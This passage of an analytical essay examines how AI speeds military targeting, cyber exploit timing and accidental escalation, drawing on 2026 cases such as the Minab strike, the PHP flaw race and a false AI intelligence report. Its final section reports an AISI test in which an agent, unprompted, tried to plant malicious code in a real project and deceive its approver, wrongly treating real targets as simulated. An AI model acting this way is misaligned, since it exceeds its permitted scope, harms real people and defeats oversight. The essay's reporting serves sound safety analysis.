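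Savings of this kind, however, make approval a larger share of the remaining delay. Suppose that choosing a target takes 600 minutes, of which a commander's review takes 6. The review is then 1 per cent of the total, and skipping it saves little. If software makes everything else 100 times faster, the rest takes about 6 minutes and the review accounts for half of the delay. For an officer who wants to go faster, the review is now the obvious step to cut. Political pressure may add to the temptation. Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* quotes the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, urging the armed forces early in 2026 to "accelerate like hell".

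Horowitz argues that whether governments would make that cut depends on how safe they feel. A state that trusts its second-strike capability, meaning its ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, has little reason to accept the risks of automation. A state that fears losing its weapons or leaders in the first minutes has more reason to, and Horowitz suggests that North Korea or even Pakistan might be relatively more tempted. He also thinks Russia's reported interest in nuclear-armed drones fits this pattern, since Russia sees itself as weaker than the United States in conventional forces.

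Fast conventional weapons could spread this fear. If leaders believe they could lose a conventional war before they have time to think, they may adopt launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack but before it lands, or give local commanders advance authority to launch. Horowitz gives several reasons why they might not: war plans already allow for sudden conventional defeat, armed forces want weapons that work and that they control, and leaders dislike limiting their own options. These are good reasons to expect caution over nuclear weapons, but they are weaker for cyber agents, where a single error seems less terrible and a ten-minute delay can take up most of the contest.

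The argument is therefore strongest for short-range and cyber conflict between actors that cannot withstand a first strike, and weakest for large states with secure nuclear forces. This is fortunate because mistakes by those states would do the most damage.

### When automation calms a crisis

Removing people from a decision does not always make war more likely. A leader who expects to die in the first strike, and fears that nobody will then give the order to retaliate, has a strong reason to fire at the first warning. If retaliation is certain even without that order, the leader can wait, and the attacker gains less from striking.

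The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or the "dead hand", on a similar idea. Horowitz reports that, by most accounts, it would respond to signs of a nuclear attack by trying to contact the general staff. If nobody answered, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order to strike. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

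Schelling's condition for peace shows both the benefit and the risk of automatic retaliation. Suppose B would gain 0.97 from a successful surprise attack on A and lose 0.97 if A attacked it. B then holds back only if the chance of a mistaken attack by A is below 3 per cent. The actual chance is 4 per cent, so B attacks. Now suppose A installs automatic retaliation. This cuts B's gain from surprise to 0.5, but a system that can fire without its leaders also raises the chance of a mistaken attack to 10 per cent. B's limit rises to 34 per cent, so B holds back, and the crisis is more stable even though A is more likely to attack by mistake.

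If B's gain and loss had started at 0.9, its limit would have been 10 per cent, and it would have held back at 4 per cent even without the machine. The machine would then have added 6 percentage points to the chance of a mistaken attack and brought no benefit. The case for automatic retaliation is therefore strong only when fear is already close to causing an attack. A government is unlikely to know when that is, and forces that can survive a first strike offer much of the same reassurance without the added risk of error.

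Automatic retaliation also deters only a rival who believes in it. The Lowy Institute article describes Horowitz's thought experiment about the Cuban missile crisis, in which the American ships blockading the island automatically fire on any Soviet ship that crosses the line. If Moscow knew this, it would be the one choosing between peace and war. But Washington would have had to convince Moscow that the ships were autonomous, and Moscow might have suspected a bluff.

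A less drastic use of automation is to give leaders more time. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, its target's officers need 12 to detect and assess the launch, and sending out orders takes 8. The leader has 10 minutes to decide. Software that detects and assesses the launch in 2 minutes would give the leader 20. Horowitz thinks such a gain could let leaders think more carefully and reduce the pressure to act on a false warning. More sensors of different kinds would help too, because one can show that another has failed.

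The weak point is the software's accuracy. No real nuclear attack of this kind has happened, so developers would have to train a launch detector on simulated ones. An enemy might also find ways to fool it. A leader who has 20 minutes and is given a wrong answer with high confidence may be worse off than one who has 10 minutes and is told that the evidence is unclear. Whether the extra time helps then depends on how people use the software's advice.

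### Supervision at high tempo

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. It produces errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine gave no alarm. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people monitoring a system without an automated aid did better than people with a very reliable but imperfect one. People with the aid missed events it did not flag, and sometimes followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and entirely reliable indicators.

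The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, or rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

They tested both failures on 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Each person had 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile by looking at its wings and tail. An AI system or a human analyst then gave advice, which was sometimes wrong, and the person could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, members of the public followed wrong advice in 9.0 per cent of trials and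 cadets in 3.9 per cent. Among only the trials with wrong advice, the estimates were 18.2 per cent for the public and 8.3 per cent for cadets, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

Both groups failed to take correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure is hard to interpret because it includes everyone who kept their original answer, and some of them may have been confident in it.

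The cadets also seemed to pay attention to how much testing the adviser had undergone. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when told that it was well tested and in 4.6 per cent when told that testing was still under way, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. This encouraging result suggests that supervisors in a hurry do not have to approve whatever a system recommends, and that training may help. Kahn and colleagues cannot show that training caused the difference, though. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent right in practice against 52 per cent for the public, although the gap in following wrong advice remained after the analysis allowed for this.

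The experiment applies less to supervising autonomous agents. It measured only errors of commission, and every participant had to look at the aircraft and answer before seeing any advice. Someone watching an agent that acts unless stopped has to notice the problem unprompted, so errors of omission are the greater danger. Better agents may increase that danger. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more errors of omission when an aid is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies, presumably because they stop checking.

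Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology too much, then too little, before their trust matches what it can do. If so, supervision should improve with experience. But agents are changing quickly, so an officer who has learned when to trust last year's system may misjudge this year's.

### The Minab school strike

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 was the first large test of AI-aided targeting at high tempo. Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications into a single picture of the battlefield. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, it also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and proposed ways to do so. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, ran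 inside Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) describes a narrower role, in which Claude helped identify points of interest but did not directly create targets.

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Twenty people working around the clock could give each target 29 minutes of one person's time, while 2,000 people could give each one 48 hours. These staffing levels come from the comparison with the Iraq war, not from Iran, but they show how a person can still approve every strike when the time available to review each one falls by a factor of 100.

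On that first morning, at least one American missile hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. Iran says at least 168 people died, most of them schoolchildren, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). A later United Nations mission put the total at 157.

The best-supported explanation is an out-of-date US record that classified the building as part of an Iranian naval facility. An intelligence analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder summarises, but the note went unseen and the relevant computer systems did not share data. The military had cut its targeting time from days to minutes, but its files were still uncorrected more than six years after the analyst's note.

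The role of AI remains in dispute. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school as a target. It also reports that David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a person made the final decision. Both accounts can be true, and automation bias could occur when a person decides on a machine's recommendation. But the sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people, and the article notes that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. If that is right, the reviewers erred because they had the same wrong information as the machine, not because they trusted it over their own judgement.

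A slower process using the same file might well have approved the same strike. The strongest reason to think speed mattered is that the error could have been found. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, which an analyst could have noticed by comparing them with older pictures. It is unclear whether anyone asked for such a comparison, but with 1,000 targets in a day, analysts could have made only a few by hand. The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026) reports that Central Command, which ran the campaign, has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. That is a sensible response if stale data was the cause, because software can compare thousands of images faster than people can.

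Software is less likely to help with the delay that followed. The Trump administration at first blamed Iran for the strike without offering evidence. The military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had hit the school, an unnamed US official told the Associated Press (2026), yet four months later the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released the Pentagon's findings. Iran's leaders had to judge whether the strike was deliberate without seeing those findings.

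## Use-it-or-lose-it pressure and capabilities that expire

A government that fears no attack can still have a reason to strike sooner rather than later. Suppose its AI agents have found a flaw in the software that runs a rival's power grid. The government could use the flaw to black out the rival's capital, but only until somebody repairs the software, so it risks losing the option each month it waits.

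This is use-it-or-lose-it pressure. Unlike preemption, it does not depend on expecting an enemy attack, and the rival in this example is not planning one. It also differs from the motive for preventive war, because a state can be growing stronger overall and still be about to lose one capability. The holder may use that capability for something short of war, such as stealing documents.

### Destruction and expiry

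A missile on an open launch pad is at risk only if the enemy decides to attack it. In this case, use-it-or-lose-it pressure is nearly the same as the pressure to preempt, and both ease when the owner hides the missile or the enemy becomes less threatening.

Knowledge of a software flaw can lose its value without any hostile act. A volunteer programmer with no connection to the dispute may find and fix the flaw at any time, in quiet years as well as in crises. A rival's promise not to attack does not relieve the pressure to use the flaw before it is fixed, and the rival can hardly promise not to repair a flaw it does not know about. Storing copies in a bunker does not protect the holder either, because one patch makes every copy useless.

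A lead in AI expires in a similar way. If an actor's agents can break into networks only because they are better than the defending agents, the advantage ends when the defenders catch up.

### When to use a cyber resource

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) presents the standard model of this choice. In the model, a "resource" is any means of exploiting a weakness in a target's computers. Its persistence, *P*, is the probability that it will still work next year if its holder does not use it now, and its stealth, *S*, is the corresponding probability if the holder does use it.

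Each year the holder sees what is at stake, but knows only the odds of what will be at stake in later years. The best policy is to pick a threshold and use the resource whenever the stakes reach it. If *q* is the chance that they do in a given year, *G* the average gain when they do, and *w* the discount factor (how much a gain next year is worth compared with the same gain today), the value of the resource is

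*V* = *q*(*G* + *wSV*) + (1 − *q*)*wPV*.

The first part covers years of use, which bring the gain plus whatever chance remains of using the resource again. The second covers years of waiting. Solving for *V* gives

*V* = *qG* / [1 − *wP* + *qw*(*P* − *S*)].

Suppose a die roll sets the stakes, so each value from 1 to 6 is equally likely, with *w* = 0.9 and *S* = 0.2. The table shows the value of the resource under each policy, with the best policy for each level of persistence in bold.

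| Lowest stakes at which the holder uses it | *P* = 0.95 | *P* = 0.5 | *P* = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 3.88 | 1.68 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 4.95 | 2.86 | 2.24 |
| 4 | **5.18** | 3.65 | 3.05 |
| 3 | 5.04 | 4.11 | 3.66 |
| 2 | 4.71 | **4.30** | 4.07 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.27 | **4.27** |

As persistence falls, the best threshold for using the resource drops from 4 to 2 to 1, and the chance that the holder uses it in the first year rises from 50 to 83 to 100 per cent.

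Using the resource gains today's stakes and leaves a future worth *wSV*, while waiting leaves a future worth *wPV*. The holder should therefore use it when the stakes exceed *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*. This threshold is 3.5 at *P* = 0.95 and 1.2 at *P* = 0.5. It falls to zero at *P* = 0.2 because the resource is then no safer in storage than in use.

Stealth has the opposite effect from persistence. A resource that will probably survive its own use is worth using for small gains. Waiting is more worthwhile when stakes are occasionally very large. If the six payoffs are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the holder should wait for a payoff of at least 16 at *P* = 0.95 and at least 4 at *P* = 0.5. If the stakes never change, as for a criminal selling stolen card numbers, waiting gains nothing, so the best policy is to start immediately.

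Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to several cases, including Stuxnet, a computer worm that disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. The worm relied on four flaws unknown to the software's makers, so its persistence was probably low. Its designers had also taken great care to hide it, and the stakes were high. According to the model, these conditions make early use the better choice, and Stuxnet was apparently used early.

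Axelrod and Iliev take their counterexample from trade rather than cyber conflict. In 2010 China controlled 97 per cent of the world's exports of rare-earth minerals and cut them off during a dispute with Japan over a detained trawler captain. Japan released the captain within three days, but it and other importers then invested in mines elsewhere. China had used up a capability that might have lasted for years, and they think it should have waited for something more important.

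They inferred the persistence and stealth of each resource after the event, so the cases illustrate the model more than they test it. A blog post from the University of Kent objected that users of the model must guess probabilities and measure things nobody can measure. That is a fair criticism of the model as a tool for planning attacks, but it matters less for the conclusion that shorter-lived resources favour earlier use, which does not depend on exact values.

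### How strong the pressure is

In the die example, low persistence changes the holder's behavior only when little is at stake. At stakes of 6, the holder uses the resource in all three columns. Expiry therefore adds attacks over minor matters more than it makes attacks more likely in the most serious crises, when a patient holder would have acted anyway.

The example also treats every use as a gain. Suppose instead that retaliation and lost trust subtract 3 from the payoff of each use, so that net payoffs run from −2 to 3. The best threshold is then 5 at *P* = 0.95 and 4 at *P* = 0.2. Expiry removes a reason to wait, but it cannot make an attack with a negative net payoff worthwhile. States that expect retaliation and lost trust should feel the pressure much less than criminals who expect to get away with an attack.

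A resource with *P* = 0.2 has an 80 per cent chance of expiring within the year, but if that risk is spread evenly, the chance of losing it during a two-week crisis is only 6 per cent. At that rate, a government has little reason to strike tonight instead of tomorrow. The pressure becomes acute only if the other side starts searching much harder for flaws during the crisis, or if everyone knows the date of the repair.

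Axelrod and Iliev assume that this year's stakes do not help to predict next year's, and note that this would be a poor assumption over very short intervals. A government in a worsening crisis may hold back its best resource because it expects to need it more next week. Their model also covers only one side's choice, although a rival may be making the same calculation about its own resource.

### How often someone else finds the same flaw

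Whether AI lowers persistence depends largely on how often two searchers find the same flaw. Before AI could do this work well, such rediscovery seemed to be rare. Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that independent searchers rediscovered only about 3 to 5 per cent of hundreds of flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers over three years. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND study by Ablon and Bogart of flaws that their finders had kept secret, put the chance of rediscovery at about 5.7 per cent a year. Those flaws stayed out of public view for 6.9 years on average. Other estimates from the period were higher, at 15 to 20 per cent within a year.

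If rediscovery always leads to a repair, and nothing else does, these rates can be used as the yearly risk of loss in the die example. The holder should wait for a 4 or higher when that risk is below about 12 per cent, a 3 or higher when it is between 12 and 30 per cent, and a 2 or higher when it is between 30 and 54 per cent. Above 54 per cent, which is more than nine times the RAND figure, the holder should strike on any roll. The older estimates therefore support a threshold of 3 or 4.

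Complicated attacks expire faster. If an attack needs four separate flaws and each has a 5.7 per cent chance of being discovered within a year, the chance of losing at least one in that year is 21 per cent.

The best-documented case from 2026 looks very different from the old averages. It concerns PHP, a programming language used by some 70 per cent of websites. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes a flaw in how PHP handles running out of memory. A developer noticed the first signs in 2024, but nobody could find a way to exploit it, and work on a fix repeatedly stalled. On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began an audit of PHP. Twelve days later, one of its researchers reported that an attacker could use the flaw to take over a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day.

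*How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) gives a weaker version, in which OpenAI and another firm later verified Calif's findings. The Foundation is probably the better authority on who reported what and when. Even so, the coincidence is less surprising than it looks, because Calif was working within an OpenAI programme for auditing open-source software. The searches therefore overlapped in time and target, and perhaps in tools. One flaw in one heavily audited project is not enough to estimate how often flaws are rediscovered in general.

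It does suggest how AI could change the rate. If many searchers use a few similar models on the same popular software, they will tend to find the same flaws at about the same time, and persistence there could fall far below the old estimates. It may fall much less in obscure industrial software that nobody audits, where an attacker targeting a port or a power station might also look. The twelve days also matter, because a government that set its agents to audit its own networks at the start of a crisis might find a rival's way in before the crisis was over.

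After the flaw was found, PHP's developers needed another 71 days to release a fix. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) explains that AI has made reports much easier to write, but a person still has to judge each one and write or review every patch. Between 1 July and mid-October, the team published 15 flaws and closed 106 other reports as invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. If AI speeds up discovery more than repair, a growing number of people will know about flaws that can still be exploited, and each will have a reason to act before a fix is released.

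### The PHP race of October 2026

Repairing PHP became a race that many people expected the attackers to win. The Foundation had planned to give the fix to large web hosts and software distributors in advance, then release it to everyone at once. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) describes how this plan failed. Rumours began spreading online two days before the planned release, and Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working. Early on 21 October, Chainguard, a distributor that had received the fix in advance, published it first, which let attackers study it while most PHP users were still waiting. The Foundation released its own patches that day, a day earlier than planned. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline.

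Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, argued that reports of attacks already under way justified releasing the fix early. Barnes (2026) replies in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports do not hold up. But the fear had some basis. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Amazon had detected an attempt on 17 October. Secrecy about a flaw can lose its value for defenders too. Once Chainguard believed that attackers knew about this one, withholding the fix seemed only to leave its own customers exposed.

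Attackers tried to exploit the flaws on a large scale after the release but seem to have rarely succeeded. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) reports that the company's sensors, some of them deliberately vulnerable, recorded 209,276 attempts and two successes between 21 and 28 October. Both successes came from one address on the last day. Poireault reported evidence of large-scale exploitation on 22 October, and Arghire (2026) wrote in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that mass activity began shortly after the patches came out. GreyNoise's counts suggest that most of these attempts failed. On 30 October, Whittaker (2026) wrote in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the expected first wave of mass hacks had not come.

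Some attacks did damage. Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls and hit targets in four countries. Ferreira (2026) wrote in a November headline, in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, that the exploit was ravaging servers, which is hard to reconcile with GreyNoise's October counts. On 3 December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether October had been a real emergency or an overreaction.

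If use-it-or-lose-it pressure is strong, anyone who secretly held the flaws and knew a fix was coming should have used them before it arrived. The attempt on 17 October fits this, though the attackers may not have known when the fix was due. The small number of early attacks is only weak evidence against the pressure, because very few actors may have held the flaws. Whittaker thinks that the attackers with a head start had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves, and that most others were held back because the flaws were hard to exploit. The largest hosts also had the patch early. The case would have been a stronger test of the pressure if the flaws had been easier to exploit or the details had leaked a month sooner.

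A capability can also expire against one target and last for years against another. Greig cites an estimate by the security group Cisco Talos that about half of vulnerable PHP systems may never receive the patch. An attacker has no need to hurry to exploit those systems. The pressure to act quickly is greatest against well-run networks that install patches within hours, which probably include many of the targets a government would most want to reach.

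### Two replies

Defenders who patch faster also recover faster, so an attack should gain less. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, however, smaller gains do not by themselves encourage the holder to wait, so they do not offset the pressure that low persistence creates to act early. If every payoff halves, the value of saving the resource for later also halves, and the holder acts in exactly the same years as before.

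Quick recovery deters attacks when attacking also harms the attacker. In the version where the attacker loses 3 with each use, halving the gains reduces the best possible result from 6 to 3. That only offsets the loss, so no attack is worth making at any level of persistence. Quick recovery therefore does most to prevent attacks when the victim can also identify and punish the attacker, because an attacker who can stay anonymous may accept the smaller gains and attack anyway.

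The other reply is that holders lose an exploit if using it reveals it, which should make them reluctant to use it. This is a good reason for restraint only if the exploit would otherwise last. Setting *S* to zero in the die example, so that every resource works only once, leaves the best thresholds at 4, 2 and 1.

Better AI defence would probably reduce both stealth and persistence, since the same agents can look for flaws and for intruders. Lower persistence encourages attackers to use a capability sooner, while lower stealth gives them reason to wait for higher stakes. Axelrod and Iliev's figures suggest that the effect of persistence is stronger. When they set stealth at half of persistence (*P*), the best threshold for using a capability falls from 4 at *P* = 1 to 1 at *P* = 0.4.

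AI may also make lost exploits easier to replace. A holder that can find another flaw next month need not worry about losing this one, but it also has less reason to save it. If the holder in the first column of the table has a 90 per cent chance of replacing a lost resource by the following year, its best threshold falls from 4 to 2, even though the original resource is as persistent as before.

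Together, these points suggest that AI will probably make minor cyberattacks more frequent, at least among holders who expect to escape punishment. Its effect on major crises is less clear. Holders who use their exploits early will have fewer left when a crisis comes, unless they can replace them quickly, but each minor attack is also another event that a rival could misread.

### A capability with an expiry date

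When a capability has a known expiry date, the pressure to use it rises as the date approaches. In a simple model, a capability works once, carries no penalty for use and expires in six months, and a die roll each month sets the value of using it that month. With six months left, the holder should wait for a 6. With five, four or three months left, a 5 is good enough, and with two months left, a 4. In the last month, the holder should use it whatever the roll. About one in eight holders would reach the last month with the capability unused.

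Something close to an expiring capability may now exist in cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies have told the US government, are withholding their methods, and see no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so the remedy is to replace the affected systems with newer standards that do not share them. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and the most critical ones earlier.

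Anyone else who knows how to exploit these weaknesses therefore has a rough deadline for using them against Anthropic and OpenAI, and a later, less certain deadline for using them against anyone slower to respond. The statement does not establish that anyone else has this knowledge, or even that the two companies found the same weaknesses. But rivals can learn from it that there is something to find, so the weaknesses may not stay secret as long.

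An actor that could read protected messages undetected, but only until a deadline, would have little reason to hold back. The most likely result is a rush to steal information. The deadline would be more dangerous if the same knowledge also let an attacker forge commands to a power grid or a weapon, because a government would then have to choose between using that access before the deadline and losing it.

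## Accidental escalation: from an error to a hostile act

Accidental escalation starts with an error, whereas a government that uses a cyberweapon before it expires has chosen to attack. Errors are common and wars are rare, so nearly all errors must stop at some point before they lead to war.

### From error to conflict

An error becomes a conflict only if four things happen. First, a machine or a person produces a false signal or does something unintended. Second, nobody catches the error in time. Third, the other side mistakes the result for a deliberate attack. Fourth, it responds in a way that looks to the first side like the aggression it had feared. From then on, both governments are reacting to real hostile acts. A false alarm can start the same chain if a country retaliates for an attack that never happened.

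Suppose that the chance of a serious error in an ordinary week is 10 per cent, and that each of the three later steps has a 10 per cent chance of going wrong if the previous one did. The chance of a conflict that week is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000, which is about one conflict every 190 years. If every figure doubles to 20 per cent, the risk becomes 16 times as high, or one conflict every 12 years.

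This calculation assumes every week is alike, but in a crisis the steps tend to fail together. The table assumes that one week in twenty is a crisis, during which each step has a 50 per cent chance of failing.

| | Ordinary week | Crisis week | Average over all weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of failure at each step | 10% | 50% | 12% |
| Chance that all four steps fail | 0.01% | 6.25% | 0.32% |

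Someone who tested each of the four steps separately, in randomly chosen weeks, would find an average failure rate of 12 per cent. Multiplying the four rates together gives an estimate of one conflict every 92 years. The true rate in this example is one every six years, and 97 per cent of the risk comes from the crisis weeks.

There are good reasons to expect this pattern. Schelling showed that frightened governments demand less evidence before they act. They are also quicker to see a rival's mistake as intentional. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, notes that states at war are more likely to treat a faulty signal as requiring a nuclear response. Checks can also share a weakness. If two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of errors independently, 1 per cent of errors get past both. If the second reviewer relies on the same AI model or out-of-date file as the first,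 and so misses 60 per cent of the errors the first missed, 6 per cent get past both.

A crisis can also strengthen some steps. Senior people pay more attention, and officers who have just seen one false alarm may be slower to believe the next.

The risk of accidental escalation also depends on how long a conflict lasts. Schram models a conventional war between two nuclear powers that can end at any moment, either in victory for one side or in an unintended nuclear exchange. If *n* is the rate at which such exchanges occur and *c* is the rate at which wars end conventionally, the chance of a nuclear ending is *n* / (*n* + *c*). Evenly matched sides fight for longer, so *c* is lower. With illustrative rates of *n* = 0.01 and *c* = 0.2 a month for an evenly matched war, the risk is 4.8 per cent. If one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning, *c* rises to 0.56 and the risk falls to 1.8 per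 cent.

Schram lists more automated launch decisions as one factor that raises *n*. If automation doubled *n* alone, the risk in the even war would nearly double, to 9.1 per cent. If it doubled both rates, the war would be half as long and the risk would stay at 4.8 per cent. In this model, faster fighting raises the risk only if it speeds up errors more than it speeds up the outcome. A government that fears an accident also has a reason to hit harder at the start, to finish the war quickly. Schram thinks this helps explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 so forcefully.

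### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty at the warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors that the alarm was false. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered it. The mistake came at a bad time, because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people.

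Petrov, the officer whose job was to assess the warning, stopped an error that the machinery had let through. A missile from the United States would have taken about half an hour to arrive, and Petrov later said he decided within about five minutes. He thought an attack with five missiles made no sense when the Americans had more than a thousand, and he distrusted the satellite system, which was new. He also said he had been only about half sure that he was right.

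The popular claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war is probably too strong. If he had reported the warning as genuine, senior officers would still have had to believe it. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that a launch would have required confirmation from several separate systems. But those officers would have had less time than Petrov did, and his endorsement would have made the warning harder to dismiss.

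An automated system might have done as well as Petrov if its designers had made it wait for ground radar to confirm the launch. But Petrov also asked what the Americans would be trying to achieve with five missiles. That reasoning is harder to build into a system because sensors can't measure intent.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot crews in the Iraq war had much less time. On 23 March 2003, ten days before the US Navy fighter was shot down, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both men on board. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars.

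A British board of inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The Tornado's identification signal was probably not working, and the battery lacked communications equipment that would have shown its crew more of the surrounding air traffic. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft's flight path changed. But waiting was risky, because a missile of that kind could have killed them.

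In both fatal shootings, the people on duty failed to stop the error, and it did not lead to further escalation only because the victims were on the same side as those who fired.

An incident on 24 March came closer to accidental escalation. An American F-16 pilot, whose instruments warned that a radar had locked on to the aircraft, fired a missile at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt, but the pilot had mistaken an error by friendly forces for an enemy threat and responded with force. The pilot and the battery's crew shared commanders who could sort the matter out, but rival states have no shared commanders.

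### The Chinese ship

During the war with Iran in the spring of 2026, American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four unnamed sources.

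*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises how an analyst at Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

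Turning the answer into a report probably did as much harm as the answer itself. A familiar format suggests to readers that the usual checks were done. Everyone who received the report relied on the same unverified claim, so more readers did not mean more checking. Schuler adds that the armed forces and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI output.

Officials found the mistake only when they looked more closely at the report just before the operation, according to the CNN passages quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). By then armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were in the air. It is unclear how much time remained, but the shortage of time was largely self-imposed, because a cargo ship at 15 knots covers only about 670 kilometres in a day and the navy could presumably have followed it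 while someone checked the manifest. Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) reports that CNN's sources also warned that pressure to produce intelligence faster could lead analysts to accept AI conclusions without enough verification. The sources said similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies.

One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". An older case suggests that war was not the most likely result. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces tracked the ship for weeks, until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port with China's agreement and found nothing. China was furious, but nobody fired a shot. AI played no part in that mistake, and the slower pace left time for a search that both governments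 could accept. An armed boarding at sea during a war would have been more dangerous, though it would have led to conflict only if China had chosen to fight.

The commanders would have boarded the ship intentionally, knowing whose it was, and only their reason would have been wrong. The boarding would therefore not have been accidental escalation in the strict sense. Such an error could be harder to repair, because a government cannot blame a boarding party on a malfunction as it can a stray missile.

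### The AI Security Institute test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave AI agents a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI had connected the agents to the internet and switched off some of the developers' safeguards against misuse. One agent, running Anthropic's model Mythos 5, went beyond the simulation. Without being instructed to, it tried to get malicious code into a real public software project and to deceive the person who could approve it.

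AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those ten runs were with Mythos 5, or about one in five of that model's 43 runs.

This is the only one of the four cases in which an autonomous agent chose the act itself. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, and nobody at the institute noticed until a general security alarm went off on the 28th. Staff then shut down the tests within about an hour, which is quick by human standards, but an agent taking one action a minute would complete 4,320 actions in the three days before the alarm. The software project's maintainer stopped the attack on it by refusing the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but concluded that the margin in several cases was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

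The conditions were unusual, and AISI cautions that it cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. In some runs, faulty instructions had led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge by the intended route. But the follow-up by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that in simulated repeats of the test, the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. If an agent can wrongly conclude that a real target is simulated, an order to leave real targets alone offers limited protection. A supervisor who reads the agent's reasoning may also find an innocent explanation for its actions.

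### Persuading the other side that it was an accident

AISI is part of a British government department. If its agent had attacked a foreign ministry and the ministry had traced the attack to AISI, Britain would have had to persuade another government that nobody had ordered it.

Suppose the foreign government initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the attack was deliberate. A denial does little to change its mind, because a guilty government would probably deny it too. If 90 per cent of deliberate attackers would claim an accident, and every innocent government would, the claim lowers the figure only to 18 per cent. Now suppose Britain opens the agent's logs to inspection, and only 10 per cent of deliberate attackers could produce convincing logs. The figure falls to about 2 per cent. In a crisis where suspicion starts at 60 per cent, the denial lowers it to 57 per cent and the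 logs to 13 per cent.

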